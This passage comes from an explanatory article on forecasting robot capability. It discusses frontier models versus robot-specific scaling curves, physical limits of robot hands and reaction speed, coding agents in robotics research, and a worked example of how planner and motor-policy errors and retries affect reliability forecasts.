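4. These routes could bypass the slow collection of robot data. A robotics company might use a new frontier model to build an accurate simulator and train a far better policy soon afterwards.
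5. An extrapolation of robot scaling laws would then give too late a date.

The scaling law could still correctly describe how much additional teleoperation helps, but robots would no longer need it.

Results from autumn 2026 support the second step for slow tasks with an arm. They also show a much closer tie to frontier progress when a general-purpose model writes the robot's program. Wang and colleagues compared five models with their scores on an index of general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

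| Model | General capability index | Success on the hardest simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34 | 18.3% |

Five models are too few to establish a formula, and they did not all use the same coding software. But for robots of this kind, forecasters have good reason to watch general-purpose models.

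ameliakmichael is careful not to predict a leap. She thinks that advanced robots may simply need more physical data than a frontier model can get without further collection. Robot models might also reach human level through today's methods first, which would make help from frontier models largely irrelevant.

### The physical limits

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even very powerful AI would not quickly solve robotics. An automated AI researcher can test a better language model on a computer, but testing a better robot requires physical trials, which are slow and expensive. Robot hands are another limit. The average man can lift 20 kilograms with each hand, while the Shadow hand that OpenAI trained can hold 4 kilograms. Researchers would also need to test how well new materials for artificial skin and muscles survive months of use.

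A reader replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not need better robot policies, because it could steer a robot as a human teleoperator does. The reply is persuasive for jobs that people already do by teleoperation, such as folding laundry, because the robot's hands are already good enough for them. It is not persuasive for jobs that need more strength or a finer sense of touch than today's robot hands have.

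An AI operator would also have to react quickly. In Anthropic's tests, a model usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond when it received one or two images. Expert drone pilots react in about 0.22 seconds, so the model would have to be 20 to 70 times faster to match them. Keeping a humanoid upright requires even faster control. According to ameliakmichael, its motion controllers send commands hundreds to thousands of times a second. A model small enough to run on the robot will probably have to handle balance for some time, even if a frontier model makes every other decision.

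### Have coding agents sped up robotics?

ameliakmichael judged that coding agents had not dramatically accelerated robotics by August 2026. Several 2026 projects show agents doing parts of a roboticist's job, but these projects do not measure how fast the field as a whole is progressing.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on real robots. People first helped coding agents build a system that resets the scene and checks whether an attempt succeeded. Without human help, the agents then read papers, changed the training code, ran the robot and tried again. They reached success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie.

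That figure was measured with several retries allowed per attempt. A policy that succeeds on 44% of single tries would succeed at least once in eight independent tries 99% of the time. All three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, a less than proportional gain. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading one another's results, so each robot stood idle for longer, and the cost of running the models grew faster than the number of robots.

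Agents have also improved robot software before deployment. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) used agents to search for better control programs and raised the success rate on one simulated benchmark from 23.5% to 44.3%. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent ran repeated training experiments for a simulated four-legged robot.

Data limited the agents too. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 train a robot policy on demonstrations that its own programs had produced. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 20.8% of the time on tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94.0% on tasks with 300 or more. These demonstrations came from a simulator, so faster simulation would have eased the shortage, but tasks that no simulator reproduces well would need real demonstrations.

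By late 2026, coding agents had clearly sped up some robot programming and experiments on narrow tasks. The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it is programming. If programming takes up half of a project's time and becomes 20 times faster, the project finishes only 1.9 times as fast, because collecting data and testing the robot take as long as before.

### Which compute curve to extrapolate

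Suppose a kitchen robot uses a frontier model to plan the work and a small motor policy to move the arm. The planner chooses wrongly in 25% of jobs, and the motor policy drops or misses something in 20%. If either mistake ruins the job and the two are independent, the robot succeeds in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of jobs and fails in 40%, like the towel-folding robot in the first section.

Take the growth rates from Epoch AI's data, about 5-fold a year for frontier training compute and 2.3-fold for robot-specific compute. Suppose both parts have a scaling exponent of 0.2 and no error floor. After t years, the share of jobs that fail is

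1 − (1 − 0.25 × 5^(−0.2t)) × (1 − 0.20 × 2.3^(−0.2t))

A forecaster who uses only one curve gets a different date:

| What the forecaster assumes | Years until 10% of jobs fail | Years until 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| All failures shrink with frontier compute | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| All failures shrink with robot-specific compute | 8.3 | 22.1 |
| Each part follows its own curve | 6.3 | 18.4 |
| Each part follows its own curve, and the robot can retry a failed movement once | 3.3 | 10.4 |

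Adding the planner's compute to the motor policy's does not solve the problem, because the planner's is so much larger that the forecaster would in effect be using the frontier curve for the arm as well.

When the planner and the motor policy are forecast with separate curves, the planner's error rate falls faster, so the motor policy causes most of the remaining failures. It causes about 93% of them when the robot's overall failure rate reaches 1%. The forecast date for high reliability therefore depends mostly on the motor policy's slower curve.

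Retries change this result. If the planner notices a dropped spoon and has the arm try again, the motor policy ruins a job only when it fails twice, which happens in 4% of jobs instead of 20%. The wait for a 1% failure rate falls from 18.4 years to 10.4, and the planner causes most of the remaining failures. This gain requires no further training of the motor policy, so a scaling law fitted to the policy alone would miss it. The gain is smaller if the arm tends to repeat its mistakes, and there is none if a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping and breaking a glass.

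Wang and colleagues cite a system of this kind, in which a language model plans, checks the results and recovers from errors while trained policies move the arm. This design raised success on a benchmark with altered scenes and instructions from 12.8% to 53.3% without further training. A forecaster could greatly improve the kitchen estimate by recording whether the planner or the arm caused each failure and how often a second attempt worked.
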